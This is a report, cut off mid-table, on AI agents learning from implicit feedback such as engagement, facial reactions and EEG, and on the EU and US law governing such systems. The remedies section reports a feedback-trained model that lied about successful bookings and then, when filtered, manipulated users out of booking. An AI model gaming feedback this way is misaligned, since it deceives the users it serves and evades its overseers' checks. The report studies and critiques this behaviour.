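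Some behavioural traces are harder to fake because they come later. A traveller who discovers at the airport that she has no ticket will complain, however pleased she was with the chatbot the day before. A programmer who finds a bug will remove the code. Whether someone knew what the agent's action was worth when she reacted therefore seems to matter more than whether she meant to give feedback. An agent can still game later traces. Cursor's coding agent, for example, learned to ask questions instead of making edits that users might reject.

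### What an engagement-ranked feed selects

Social media feeds have used behavioural traces for longer than chatbots have. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including deliberate acts such as retweeting and passive ones such as staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the resulting feed showed people what they said they wanted.

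The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, before the person could see them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them. Comparing the two sets controls for whom people choose to follow, so any difference should come from the algorithm.

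The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than recent tweets did, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random tweet from the algorithm would be angrier than a random recent one about 63% of the time. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made readers feel worse about those opponents. Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

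Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. For political tweets, then, engagement and stated preferences differed, as the model by Kleinberg and colleagues would predict if people engage on impulse. For example, someone who replies angrily to a tweet may wish she hadn't seen it.

The audit doesn't show that people would be better off without the algorithm. Readers felt happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious when reading the tweets it chose. People may also misreport what they want, since someone may not want to admit that she enjoys a political fight. Still, the audit is more direct evidence about behavioural traces than the GPT-4o update, because Twitter's ranking used some reactions that people hadn't meant as ratings. The problem could be worse for chatbots, because a chatbot can write whatever gets the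 reaction, while Twitter's algorithm could only choose among existing tweets.

### What the remedies achieved

Researchers and companies have tried several remedies, with mixed results.

| Remedy | Tested on | Reported effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data | Williams and colleagues' simulations | Little reduction in harmful behaviour | Better scores on safety tests |
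| Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations | The same simulations | Often less harm, but no type of filter was clearly best | Subtler manipulation in the booking setting |
| Ranking tweets by what users say they want | The tweets that Milli and colleagues collected | Less angry, partisan and hostile content | Possibly more tweets that users already agree with |

The safety examples may have done more harm than good for a company that relied on standard tests, because they made a harmful model look safer. Filtering worked better, but in the booking setting it caught the model's lies about successful bookings, so the model learned to discourage people from booking at all. For example, it might ask a user whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user would eventually find out that a booking had not gone through, but she might never realise that the chatbot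 had talked her out of a trip because of a software error.

Williams and colleagues were surprised that filtering worked so poorly. In the therapy and political settings, it removed much of the harmful material from the training data, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. The researchers also tried training the model against the harmful conversations instead of discarding them, and rating harm on a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. Combining these two changes didn't produce the sum of their separate benefits.

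OpenAI's main remedy was to restore the old model. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. With that rule in place, the expert testers' doubts could have blocked the April update despite the A/B test. In its shorter account, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It published both accounts within days of the rollback, and neither includes measurements of whether these changes work.

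Ranking by stated preferences addresses the cause more directly, but it requires asking people about individual tweets, which few would put up with every day. Milli and colleagues cite an earlier method that would need fewer answers. It uses passive engagement only as far as that engagement predicts what users say they want to see. A feed built this way would use people's explicit answers to learn what lingering on a tweet indicates about their preferences.

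## What the law allows and what people accept

A company needs legal permission to read its customers' reactions. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and was amended in July 2026. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions. It treats other emotion recognition as high-risk and requires companies to tell people when they use it.

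### What counts as emotion recognition

Under the Act, an emotion recognition system is an AI system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give facial images, voice, keystrokes, eye tracking and EEG as example sources of such data.

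Under the Commission's reading of the Act, biometric data don't have to reveal who the person is. The definition in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is narrower and covers only data that can identify someone. A company could object that, according to the Act's preamble, "biometric data" should be interpreted in light of the GDPR (European Commission, *Recital 14*). A court could agree, because the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

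The purpose of the system matters too. Under the February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, concluding that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but noticing that she is smiling does not.

### Whether a reaction mapping is included

The EMPATHIC network maps facial movements to a reward without naming an emotion. The Act doesn't mention such mappings, so the following is an interpretation of its text, not a ruling by any authority.

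The designers could argue that the network only detects expressions, which the Act permits, and that a preference isn't an emotion. Someone can prefer that her vacuum clean the kitchen first without feeling anything about it.

The opposing argument seems stronger. Detecting a frown stops being exempt once a system uses the frown to infer an emotion, and the Act's list of emotions includes satisfaction. Estimating from someone's face whether she liked what a robot did is hard to distinguish from estimating whether she was satisfied. The European Commission also warns companies against avoiding the rules by calling an emotion an attitude. Its examples of high-risk systems include software that tracks players' faces, posture and gaze to find out which parts of a game need improving, which is close to implicit feedback. That software infers named emotions such as frustration, so the example isn't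 conclusive, but a company that relied on this difference would be taking a considerable risk.

Other kinds of implicit feedback raise different questions:

| Signal | Biometric data? | Emotion or intention? | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, mapped to reward | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| EEG, decoded as "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| EEG, decoded as a noticed error | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
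| Gaze, used to predict a preferred answer | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mouse movement, used the same way | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| Record of suggestions accepted or edits kept | Probably not | Sometimes | Probably not |
| Content of typed replies | No | Often | No |

An error-related potential shows that someone noticed a mistake, which is more like a thought than a feeling. Detecting one may still count as emotion recognition, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines apply that term to a school's attempt to infer students' interest and attention. Using where someone last looked to predict which image they will choose might also count as inferring an intention.

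Mouse movement is a newer addition to the behavioural biometrics in the EU guidelines. The 2025 guidelines listed keystrokes and eye tracking, and the 2026 draft added "click patterns". The law firm Jones Day points out in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) that companies may not think of such signals as biometric. The draft guidelines describe behavioural biometrics as repeated motions, including their rhythm and pressure. That description fits a recording of how a user moved the mouse, but not a log entry showing that the user pressed Tab to accept a line of code.

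According to the Commission, inferring emotions from what someone typed doesn't use biometric data, but inferring them from how they typed does. A chatbot company can therefore search its logs for complaints, as WildFeedback did, without running an emotion recognition system. If it also used typing speed to detect frustration, it would be running one.

### The ban in workplaces and schools

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

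The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include home offices and other virtual or temporary sites, and it applies the ban to contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. The ban stops a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but not its customers' anger. In education, the ban applies when an institution is involved. Someone may choose a language app that infers emotions from her face, but a school may not require its students to use the same app. A tutoring program that detected confusion from students' faces would fall under the ban as soon as a school adopted it.

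The ban applies even when people consent. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission interprets both narrowly. The medical exception covers certified medical devices, not general monitoring of stress or well-being. The robot coach from the 2024 ERR@HRI competition led employees through well-being exercises at work. A commercial version therefore probably couldn't read their faces for signs of displeasure.

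Safety here means protecting life and health, not property. A factory might use a robot arm that works beside people on an assembly line, like the one Stiber, Taylor and Huang built. The factory could perhaps justify a camera that stops the arm when a worker looks alarmed, if nothing less intrusive would protect her. But it couldn't use the recordings to learn how she likes the parts arranged, because employers may not use data collected under the safety exception for any other purpose.

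The AI Act's ban is a strong reason for products used at work to learn from behavioural traces instead. Under the Act, Cursor can check whether programmers keep an edit, but an employer that let a coding assistant watch programmers' faces for the same purpose would probably be breaking the law.

Critics think the rules are incoherent. EUobserver complains that the Act's definition mentions emotions and intentions while the ban mentions only emotions, and that the ban does not cover border control, healthcare and public services. The Commission responds to the first complaint by reading the definition and the ban as similar in scope.

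### High-risk systems and the duty to inform

Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. The maker has to manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026), which amends the Act, postponed these requirements but left the ban and the duty to inform in place.

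| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

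A maker can sometimes exempt a system in a high-risk category by documenting why it meets one of the Act's conditions for an exemption, but not if the system profiles people. Under EU law, profiling includes using automated processing to evaluate someone's personal preferences. Preference alignment from facial reactions does this, so the exemption is very unlikely to apply.

Launching early might help a little, because systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. It is unclear how this applies to an agent that keeps learning. Retraining the same network on new recordings may not change its design, but adding a microphone probably would.

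The duty to inform falls on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the system under its own authority. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on this duty require deployers to inform everyone exposed, including children, no later than the first exposure. For a computer game, they suggest a pop-up before the game starts. The notice doesn't have to explain why the system is running, but data protection law separately requires that explanation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

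A company that meets this legal duty will be recording people who know it is reading their faces. Some of them will exaggerate their expressions, as people in the Amsterdam museum study tended to do when they knew their expressions counted, and others will try to keep a straight face. Researchers can ask volunteers to agree to filming without explaining exactly what they are looking for, as the EMPATHIC team did, but a company has to tell its users more. Data from its product may therefore be less implicit than the laboratory data that justified building it.

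### Consent and purpose under the GDPR

A system that complies with the AI Act may still be unlawful. The European Commission stresses that telling people about a system doesn't make it lawful, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the GDPR may prohibit a system that the Act allows.

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as health data and biometric data used to identify someone. *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann, Sears and colleagues, 2023) points out that emotion data aren't explicitly among them. A recording of someone's frown may therefore be ordinary personal data if nobody uses it to identify them, while a brain recording that reveals epilepsy would be health data.

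Ordinary personal data still need a legal basis, and consent is the most realistic one for a camera that reads faces in a living room. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. If the vacuum cleaned only after its owner agreed to have her face read, her consent would probably not be freely given, because cleaning doesn't require reading her face.

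The GDPR also lets companies use data only for the purposes they collected it for, or compatible ones. Many robot vacuums already carry cameras to avoid furniture, but a maker couldn't quietly start using that footage to read owners' facial expressions. An owner's consent to let her vacuum learn from her face also doesn't cover training an advertising system on that data. This limit is a particular problem for reaction mappings, which are appealing largely because engineers can train them on one task and reuse them on another. The maker should describe the planned reuse when it asks for consent, but a request that covers every future product would not count as specific.

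### US states, China and UNESCO

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so much depends on the state. Illinois has the strictest well-established rules on face data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry, among other things. Before collecting them, a company has to tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless.

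Several newer laws concern brain data. Colorado added neural data to its privacy law in 2024, but only where a company uses or intends to use the data to identify people. The law might therefore not cover a headset that only detects when its wearer notices an error. California's law, in force since January 2025, has no such condition. It treats neural data as sensitive and lets consumers limit how businesses use it, but it excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, such as a person's face. Montana and Connecticut have since passed neural data laws too.

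The protection these laws give depends on which sensor recorded the data. If a company used both brain signals and facial expressions to learn that someone disliked an answer, different rules could apply to the two recordings, even though the company learned the same thing from each. The EU's definition of emotion recognition treats bodily reactions alike, but it still distinguishes them from typed text.

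China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 classifies biometric data as sensitive. Companies may process such data only for a specific purpose and when sufficiently necessary. If they rely on consent, they must obtain it separately, so a general acceptance of terms isn't enough. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and also addresses data from other sources that can reveal mental states.

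### The same robot in the EU and in Illinois

Suppose a company sells a vacuum that films people's faces, measures their facial movements and sends the measurements to the company's servers, where a reaction mapping estimates whether they liked what the vacuum did. The table is an analysis of what the company would probably have to do, assuming that the mapping counts as emotion recognition in the EU and that the measurements count as a scan of face geometry in Illinois.

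| Person filmed | European Union | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Inform her before the first recording and obtain consent under the GDPR | Give written notice and obtain a signed release |
| Visiting friend | Inform her and obtain her own consent | Obtain her own signed release |
| Young child | Inform the child suitably and obtain a parent's consent | Obtain a release from a parent |
| Paid cleaner | Possibly banned, whatever she agrees to | Obtain her own signed release |

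In the EU, the maker will also have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027. In Illinois, the maker has to publish and follow a policy for deleting the data.

Getting consent from the owner is easy, because she can read a notice and sign a release when she sets up the robot vacuum. But she can't consent for a visiting friend, who wouldn't see a pop-up on the owner's phone either, so the robot would need to inform guests with a light, a sign or a spoken notice. In Illinois, if 10,000 vacuums each filmed four guests without a release, damages at $1,000 a person could come to $40 million.

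The maker might have a defence if its measurements of a frown can't identify the person frowning. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Illinois law didn't cover facial measurements that couldn't identify anyone. The case concerned people who had no Facebook account but appeared in photos their friends had uploaded. Illinois courts, however, don't have to follow a federal court's interpretation of Illinois law.

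The paid cleaner raises a legal problem mainly in the EU. The Commission counts any setting where someone works as a workplace, and it accepts cameras that assess a supermarket's customers only if they don't track its employees. It might not treat a private home the same way, since the vacuum's owner isn't using it to supervise anyone. The safe choice is to turn the feature off while the cleaner is there.

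To ignore everyone except the owner, the vacuum has to recognise her, which means comparing every face it sees with a stored record of hers. This comparison uses biometric data for identification, so it brings in the stricter GDPR rules and weakens the defence from the Meta case. Trying to protect guests this way could therefore create a bigger legal problem than reading frowns did. A less risky design would record only during short sessions that the owner starts after everyone in the room has agreed, and would discard any session in which another person walks in.

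Keeping the data on the vacuum would also help. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court dismissed a claim against Apple because the fingerprint and face data stayed on users' own devices. In the EU, people who use an AI system for personal purposes aren't deployers, and the GDPR doesn't apply to purely household activities. The maker would still have duties as the provider of a high-risk system. But if the maker never ran the system or received the data, there might be no deployer with a duty to inform the guests, so they could know less even though their privacy was better protected. The maker would also lose the recordings it needs to improve the mapping for other customers.

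### What people would agree to

The experiments described earlier provide only indirect evidence of whether people would accept such a vacuum. Hundreds of museum visitors let a camera record their faces, and online workers let a website track their gaze. But they had all volunteered for a short study, and the workers were paid, which is very different from agreeing to have a camera in the living room for years.

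People's stated attitudes may also be a poor guide to what they do. Someone who says she objects to cameras at home may still buy a vacuum with one because it cleans well, while someone who sees no problem in principle may cover the lens when friends visit. The study of AI writing assistance found a similar gap between attitudes and behavior, though it didn't cover privacy.

Usage figures can overstate acceptance. If the maker turned the feature on by default and only 2% of owners switched it off, the maker might conclude that the other 98% accepted it. But most people ignore the rating buttons next to a chatbot's answer, and they may well ignore a switch deep in a settings menu too. Leaving the feature on doesn't clearly show that they consent to it, just as not rating an answer doesn't clearly show whether they found it good.

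A better test would be to leave the feature off by default, explain to a random sample of owners what it records, and count how many turn it on and still have it on three months later. Offering some of them a version that processes everything on the vacuum would show how much that reassures people. The maker would also have to ask the other people in the home, because sales and settings reflect only the choices of whoever controls the vacuum.

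## What a product would need: data, task range and robustness

Even if the law and the customers allow a company to record customers' reactions, the agent still has to learn the right things from those reactions. Knox and his co-authors wrote in 2020 that their work on EMPATHIC was "not intended to be production-ready" and listed much of what it lacked. Each gap implies something a product would need.

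| What the 2020 study lacked | What a product would need | Progress since |
|---|---|---|
| More than one training task | Recordings from many tasks, and tests on tasks outside the training data | Several new datasets, but little evidence of transfer |
| Observers with anything else to do | A way to tell which reactions are about the agent | Recordings of busy and distracted people, and a robot that checks whether it has just moved |
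| Actions with long-term consequences | Feedback that comes after the consequences are clear | Mainly theory |
| Rewards on a continuous scale | An estimate of how good or bad an action was | An early study of blood flow in the brain |
| A model of changing expectations | A way to adjust for what the agent has done before | Clearer evidence of the problem |

### The recordings that exist

Of EMPATHIC's 17 participants, 14 had studied or worked in AI or robotics. They may react to a robot's mistakes differently from most customers, for instance because they find the mistakes interesting. The dataset was also small. When the researchers trained a network directly on the video, without OpenFace, it did no better than a program that always predicted the overall share of each reward. They suspect the causes were too little data and too little tuning.

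Researchers have since released larger collections. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) contains recordings of people playing Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot and of people posing for a robot photographer. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (Bremers, Parreira and colleagues, 2023) contains recordings, made with people's own webcams, of them watching 46 short videos, most of which show a person or a robot failing at something. The table compares these with EMPATHIC and the ERR@HRI competitions.

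| Dataset | People | Amount | Setting | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPATHIC | 17 | 51 taxi sessions and 98 robot-arm episodes | Watching an agent in a laboratory | Money the agent earned or lost |
| BAD | 54 | about 12.6 hours | Watching videos online | Whether the video showed a failure |
| REACT, game | 72 | 14.4 hours | Playing alongside a robot | Participants' ratings of the robot |
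| REACT, photography | 40 | 2.7 hours | Posing for a robot | Participants' ratings of the robot |
| ERR@HRI 2024 | 23 | 89 sessions | Coaching at work | Robot mistakes, awkwardness and breakdowns |
| ERR@HRI 2.0 | 42 | 15.8 hours | Talking with a robot or voice assistant | Robot errors and users' attempts to correct them |
| ERR@HRI 3.0, "Bad Idea" | 29 | 0.5 hours | Watching scenes that stop before the outcome | Whether the viewer expected trouble |

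These datasets cover 277 people in total, and the five with a reported length add up to about 46 hours. For comparison, Meta trained its model of heart reactions on a million examples. Only the coaching study followed people over several weeks. It lasted four weeks, whereas someone may keep a robot vacuum for years.

These datasets are limited more by their labels than by their size. Most of the labels record whether something went wrong, not whether the person would have preferred something else. REACT is especially useful because it contains both bodily reactions and participants' own ratings of the robot. *RFM-HRI* (2026) covers reactions to medical robots that fail while fetching items, and how people would like the robot to recover.

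Privacy makes it harder to share better data. For ERR@HRI 2.0, Cao and colleagues released 581 measurements of each user's face, voice and words, but no video. A year later, Parreira and colleagues released raw video, but only to teams that signed an agreement not to pass it on. Releasing only measurements gives participants more protection, but researchers then can't check the video for something the measurements left out, such as a phone in someone's hand.

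### How many reactions an agent needs

Suppose an agent wants to know whether its user prefers A or B, and starts out thinking that each is equally likely. Each reaction points to the right answer with probability $p$. If the reactions that favour A outnumber those that favour B by $d$, the odds that she prefers A are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^d$$

To be 95% confident, the agent needs odds of 19 to 1. After $n$ independent reactions, the right answer leads by $(2p-1)n$ on average, so the agent needs roughly

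$$n \approx \frac{\ln 19}{(2p-1)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

| Accuracy of each reaction | Lead needed | Reactions needed | A system with similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 14.7 | about 147 | The 2026 baseline that read new people's faces for signs that they expected trouble (57%) |
| 64% | 5.1 | about 18 | Mouse and gaze features while people compared chatbot answers (64%) |
| 80% | 2.1 | about 4 | EEG from people judging an image (81%) |

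If the owner of a robot vacuum visibly reacted to it once an evening, the agent would need, on average, nearly five months to learn one preference at 55% accuracy, less than three weeks at 64% and four days at 80%. Even modest gains in accuracy would therefore save a lot of time. Some agents would need longer than average. After 147 reactions at 55% accuracy, the majority would favour the right answer only about 89% of the time.

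More data doesn't help if the mapping makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the mapping is right 80% of the time for nine users in ten, but only 20% of the time for the tenth, who smiles when she is frustrated. Its overall accuracy is 74%, which looks good. But the tenth user's agent will typically be 95% confident of the wrong answer after about four reactions, and further reactions will make it more confident.

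A bias can also affect just one of the options. If the vacuum shines a light in its owner's eyes when it goes through the kitchen, she will squint whenever it takes that route. An agent that reads squinting as displeasure would conclude that she dislikes the route, and more evenings of data wouldn't correct the mistake. If the agent instead read her resting face as slightly displeased, it could still compare two routes, because the error would lower both scores by the same amount.

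Repeated reactions from one person also tend to share the same errors. Survey statisticians use a formula for this. If the errors in $n$ reactions have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the reactions are worth about as much as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, an agent would need 171 reactions to match 18 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, no number of reactions from that person would ever be worth more than ten independent ones. Spreading observations over different days and rooms should lower the correlation.

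For the same reason, a company has to test a mapping on many people, not just on many reactions. Suppose the mapping is backwards for one person in 20. The ERR@HRI test sets of 2025 and 2026 contained five to nine people each. A random sample of five would include such a person only 23% of the time, and a sample of nine only 37%. A company would need to test 59 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

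### Tasks where reactions can teach something

An agent can learn from a reaction only if someone notices what the agent did and reacts before much else has happened. A robot arm on a table meets both conditions. In EMPATHIC's recycling task, each episode lasted less than 20 seconds and contained at most one event that earned or lost money, so there was little doubt about what people were reacting to.

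Reactions were harder to match to errors with the coffee robot that Stiber and colleagues left in a university hallway. People first reacted to an error an average of 18.8 seconds after it became visible. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so most people probably reacted sooner than average while a few took a minute or more. The EMPATHIC researchers considered only reactions up to 3.6 seconds after an event, and an agent with that limit would miss the slow reactions.

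Some people also reacted more strongly to the consequences of an error than to the error itself. In one case, the coffee robot dropped a capsule on the floor, made the loading movements without it, and brewed plain hot water. A user who wasn't watching closely might notice only the water. If the robot linked her reaction to its most recent action, it would treat the brewing or serving as the error.

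A car is a more promising setting in some respects. The driver sits in a fixed position, a camera can be close to her face (though the lighting is often poor), and she feels hard braking immediately. But she is watching the road, so if she grimaces just after the car brakes, she may be annoyed at the driver in front. Comparing her reactions to hard and gentle braking in similar traffic would remove some of this noise. Her reactions might be useful for adjusting braking or following distance, but probably not for choosing a route, because she may not discover that a route was slow until she arrives.

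People who use a chat assistant normally read its answers and can react to them. The assistant has to work out which sentence they are reacting to, and mouse or gaze position can narrow this down when the answer is long. A harder problem is that many answers have delayed effects. Someone can react immediately to an answer's tone or length, but might not find out for weeks whether its tax advice was right.

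Bodily reactions are least useful for an agent that works unobserved for hours. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 decisions overnight and its user frowns at the result in the morning. One frown can't show which decisions she disliked. The agent could show her a summary of the ten most important decisions and record her reaction to each, but she would have to read the summary, so giving feedback would take extra effort. For this kind of work, behavioural traces such as which edits she keeps seem more useful than her facial expressions.

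Some theory covers feedback that comes only at the end of a task. In the most general version of interaction-grounded learning described earlier, the guaranteed limit on the agent's average shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of conversations, so halving it takes 16 times as many conversations. Real agents may learn faster than that, but a single user is unlikely to provide enough long tasks for a company to rely on the guarantee.

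### New people and new settings

Bremers and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops when a program is tested on a new face. They trained three versions of a small neural network to tell from single video frames whether someone was reacting to a failure, labelling the frames differently for each version. When the training and test data included the same people, the F1 scores were between 90% and 95%. When they tested on one person at a time and left that person out of the training data, two versions did no better than chance and the third averaged 64%.

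Both results are probably too optimistic. The researchers extracted 30 frames per second, and if they divided the frames at random, the test data would have contained near-copies of training frames. The 64% comes from four held-out people, who had watched the same 12 videos as the people in the training data. The network may have learned to recognise responses to those videos, or even the light the videos cast on viewers' faces. A related network, the 2026 competition's baseline, barely beat chance on nine new people from this dataset.

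The EEG decoders described earlier seem to transfer better, but the evidence is less clear than it looks. In one part of their November 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues write that they trained each person's decoder on data from the other eleven people, but in another they write that they trained it on that person's own data. If the second description is right, their results don't show that a decoder works on someone whose data it wasn't trained on.

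Accuracy can also drop when the task or device changes. *A Study on Domain Generalization for Failure Detection through Human Reactions* (2024) cites a review which found that automated face analysis often generalises poorly to new settings. The amount of feedback can differ too. In the ERR@HRI 2.0 recordings, a social robot made 85 errors while discussing policy questions with users, and a voice assistant made 88. Users interrupted the robot to correct it 82 times, but the voice assistant only 27 times. The conversations came from two different studies, so the device may not be the reason. But an agent that learned from the robot's users how often people object would probably be too confident that the voice assistant's users were satisfied.

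The effects of culture and disability are mostly unknown. BAD includes people from several continents, but Bremers and colleagues warn that it is skewed in age, ethnicity and location. The papers on BAD, REACT and the two later competitions don't report accuracy by culture or disability. Some people with Parkinson's disease or facial paralysis show little expression, and an agent that treats the absence of a frown as approval would serve them worst. Knox and colleagues warn that a mapping may fail for people whom the training data underrepresents, and suggest that training on specific users could help. Until companies show that such training helps, the agent should be able to treat a face as uninformative, and the product should work just as well for someone who uses only buttons.

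Many recordings may also be unusable. In the online Space Invaders study, Bremers and colleagues recruited 109 people and excluded 55 who watched too few of the videos or whose recordings had problems such as bad lighting or poor framing. A company can't exclude half its customers, so it should report how often its product gets a usable view of the user, as well as how accurate the product is when it does.

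### Distraction and change over time

People looked at or used their phones in 38% of interactions with the coffee robot, and looked away from it in 56%. Stiber and colleagues still found a reaction to 42 of the 43 errors. But the annotators knew when the errors had happened, and people smiled, talked and leaned in throughout, so an annotator could have found something that resembled a reaction in almost any stretch of video.

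Grimaces and attempts to help the robot were much more informative than smiles. People smiled after 60% of errors, but they also smiled at other times in 62% of interactions. They grimaced after 21% of errors and stepped in to help after 44%, and the annotators saw neither reaction at other times. A robot might therefore learn more by watching for people reaching in to help than by trying to interpret smiles. Reaching in is partly a deliberate correction, but it doesn't require the user to think about teaching the robot.

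Reactions also fade as people get used to a robot. In the *REACT* game, Candon and colleagues added up the activity of participants' facial muscles each time the robot came over to help. Participants were more expressive during its first visit in game 3 than during its third visit in game 4, although the robot was doing much the same thing. In the photography sessions, expressiveness declined slightly over 24 robot actions, although it tended to rise within each group of four actions before a photo. That decline explained little of the variation in expressiveness. Both experiments lasted an hour or less, so they can't show what happens over months.

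A product that ignored this decline could mistake boredom for satisfaction, since its users would frown less even if it didn't improve. After seeing the coffee robot fail at a step, several returning users also began reacting when it succeeded, and one remarked, "oh it worked this time". The same success might have got no reaction if the robot had never failed. An agent should therefore compare a reaction with the same person's recent reactions to similar events, and occasionally ask the person whether its interpretation is right.

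### Faked reactions and misuse

Someone who knows that an agent learns from her facial expressions can try to manipulate the agent. This does little harm if the agent is her own robot vacuum, but the risk is greater when other people depend on it. Knox and his co-authors give the example of a hospital robot that learns to move through busy walkways without getting in the way. A staff member who scowled whenever the robot came near her ward could teach it to stay away, even if her patients needed the supplies it carried.

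A more accurate mapping makes the agent easier to fool if the agent takes it at face value. Suppose the hospital robot is undecided about a route. If it believes each reaction is 80% accurate, three faked scowls would make it 98% confident that the route is bad. If it believes each reaction is 55% accurate, the same three scowls would raise its confidence to only 65%. For behaviour that affects many people, the designers could limit each person's influence, for instance by counting only one reaction per person a day, and require a human to approve major changes.

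The company itself might misuse the mapping. Knox and his co-authors warn that someone could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent, then use the reactions to make the messages more persuasive. A mapping that can predict whether a person liked what a robot did might also predict whether she liked a slogan. The company can reduce the temptation by deleting recordings once the mapping has processed them.

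### What asking the user adds

Many of these problems are less serious if, as Candon proposes, the agent uses reactions mainly to decide when to ask a question. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested how much questions and corrections help. Their system, PAHF, keeps short written notes on each user's preferences and follows three steps:

1. It looks for notes that are relevant to the user's request. If the request is still ambiguous, it asks a question.
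2. It acts.
3. If the user corrects it, it adds a note or rewrites an old one.

For example, the agent might ask a user which drink she likes and note that she likes cola. If it later brings her cola when she is sleepy, she can say she prefers tea then, and the agent updates the note.

The researchers tested PAHF on household errands for 40 users and online shopping for 20. All the users were simulated, mainly by language models. After the agent had learned the users' preferences, the researchers changed them and let it learn again. The table gives the share of new tasks the agent got right after each round of learning, when it could no longer ask questions or receive corrections.

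| Agent | Errands, original preferences | Errands, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Most of the improvement came from corrections. Adding questions raised the final success rate by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points, and the smallest of these gains is within the margin of error. Questions helped more at the start, when they prevented mistakes that an agent with only corrections had to make before it could learn. But an agent with only questions did badly on errands once preferences had changed. It was confident in its notes by then, so it stopped asking and kept acting on outdated preferences.

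Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose a user makes $T$ requests, a fraction $\gamma$ of which are ambiguous, and her preferences change $K$ times. If the agent asks $k$ questions about each ambiguous request, and each question has $m$ possible answers that divide the remaining options evenly, the expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}$$

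With 1,000 requests, 200 of them ambiguous, and five changes of preference, this expression is 205 if the agent asks nothing, 55 if it asks one question with four possible answers, and about 18 if it asks two. The proof assumes that the agent fixes its notes completely after one correction, which is optimistic if a preference depends on mood or the time of day.

The simulated users were also unusually helpful, because they corrected the agent whenever it made a mistake. Real users often say nothing, and implicit feedback might help most in those cases. If the agent brings someone a cola and she frowns, it could ask whether she would have preferred something else. Without the frown, it would have been too confident to ask, and her answer would show what the frown meant. Liang and colleagues didn't test this combination of implicit feedback and questions.

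Even a poor detector could be useful in this role. Suppose an agent gets 10 actions in 100 wrong, and its detector flags 4 of the 10 mistakes and 9 of the 90 correct actions. If the agent asked about each flagged action, it would ask 13 questions and uncover 4 mistakes. If it asked 13 questions at random moments, it would uncover only 1.3 mistakes on average. Whether users would put up with the nine unnecessary questions probably depends on how serious the mistakes are.

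### A staged release

A company could introduce a reaction mapping in stages, giving it more influence only after it passes a test. The stages and thresholds below are proposals, not established standards. A riskier product would need stricter ones.

| Stage | What happens | Proposed pass condition |
|---|---|---|
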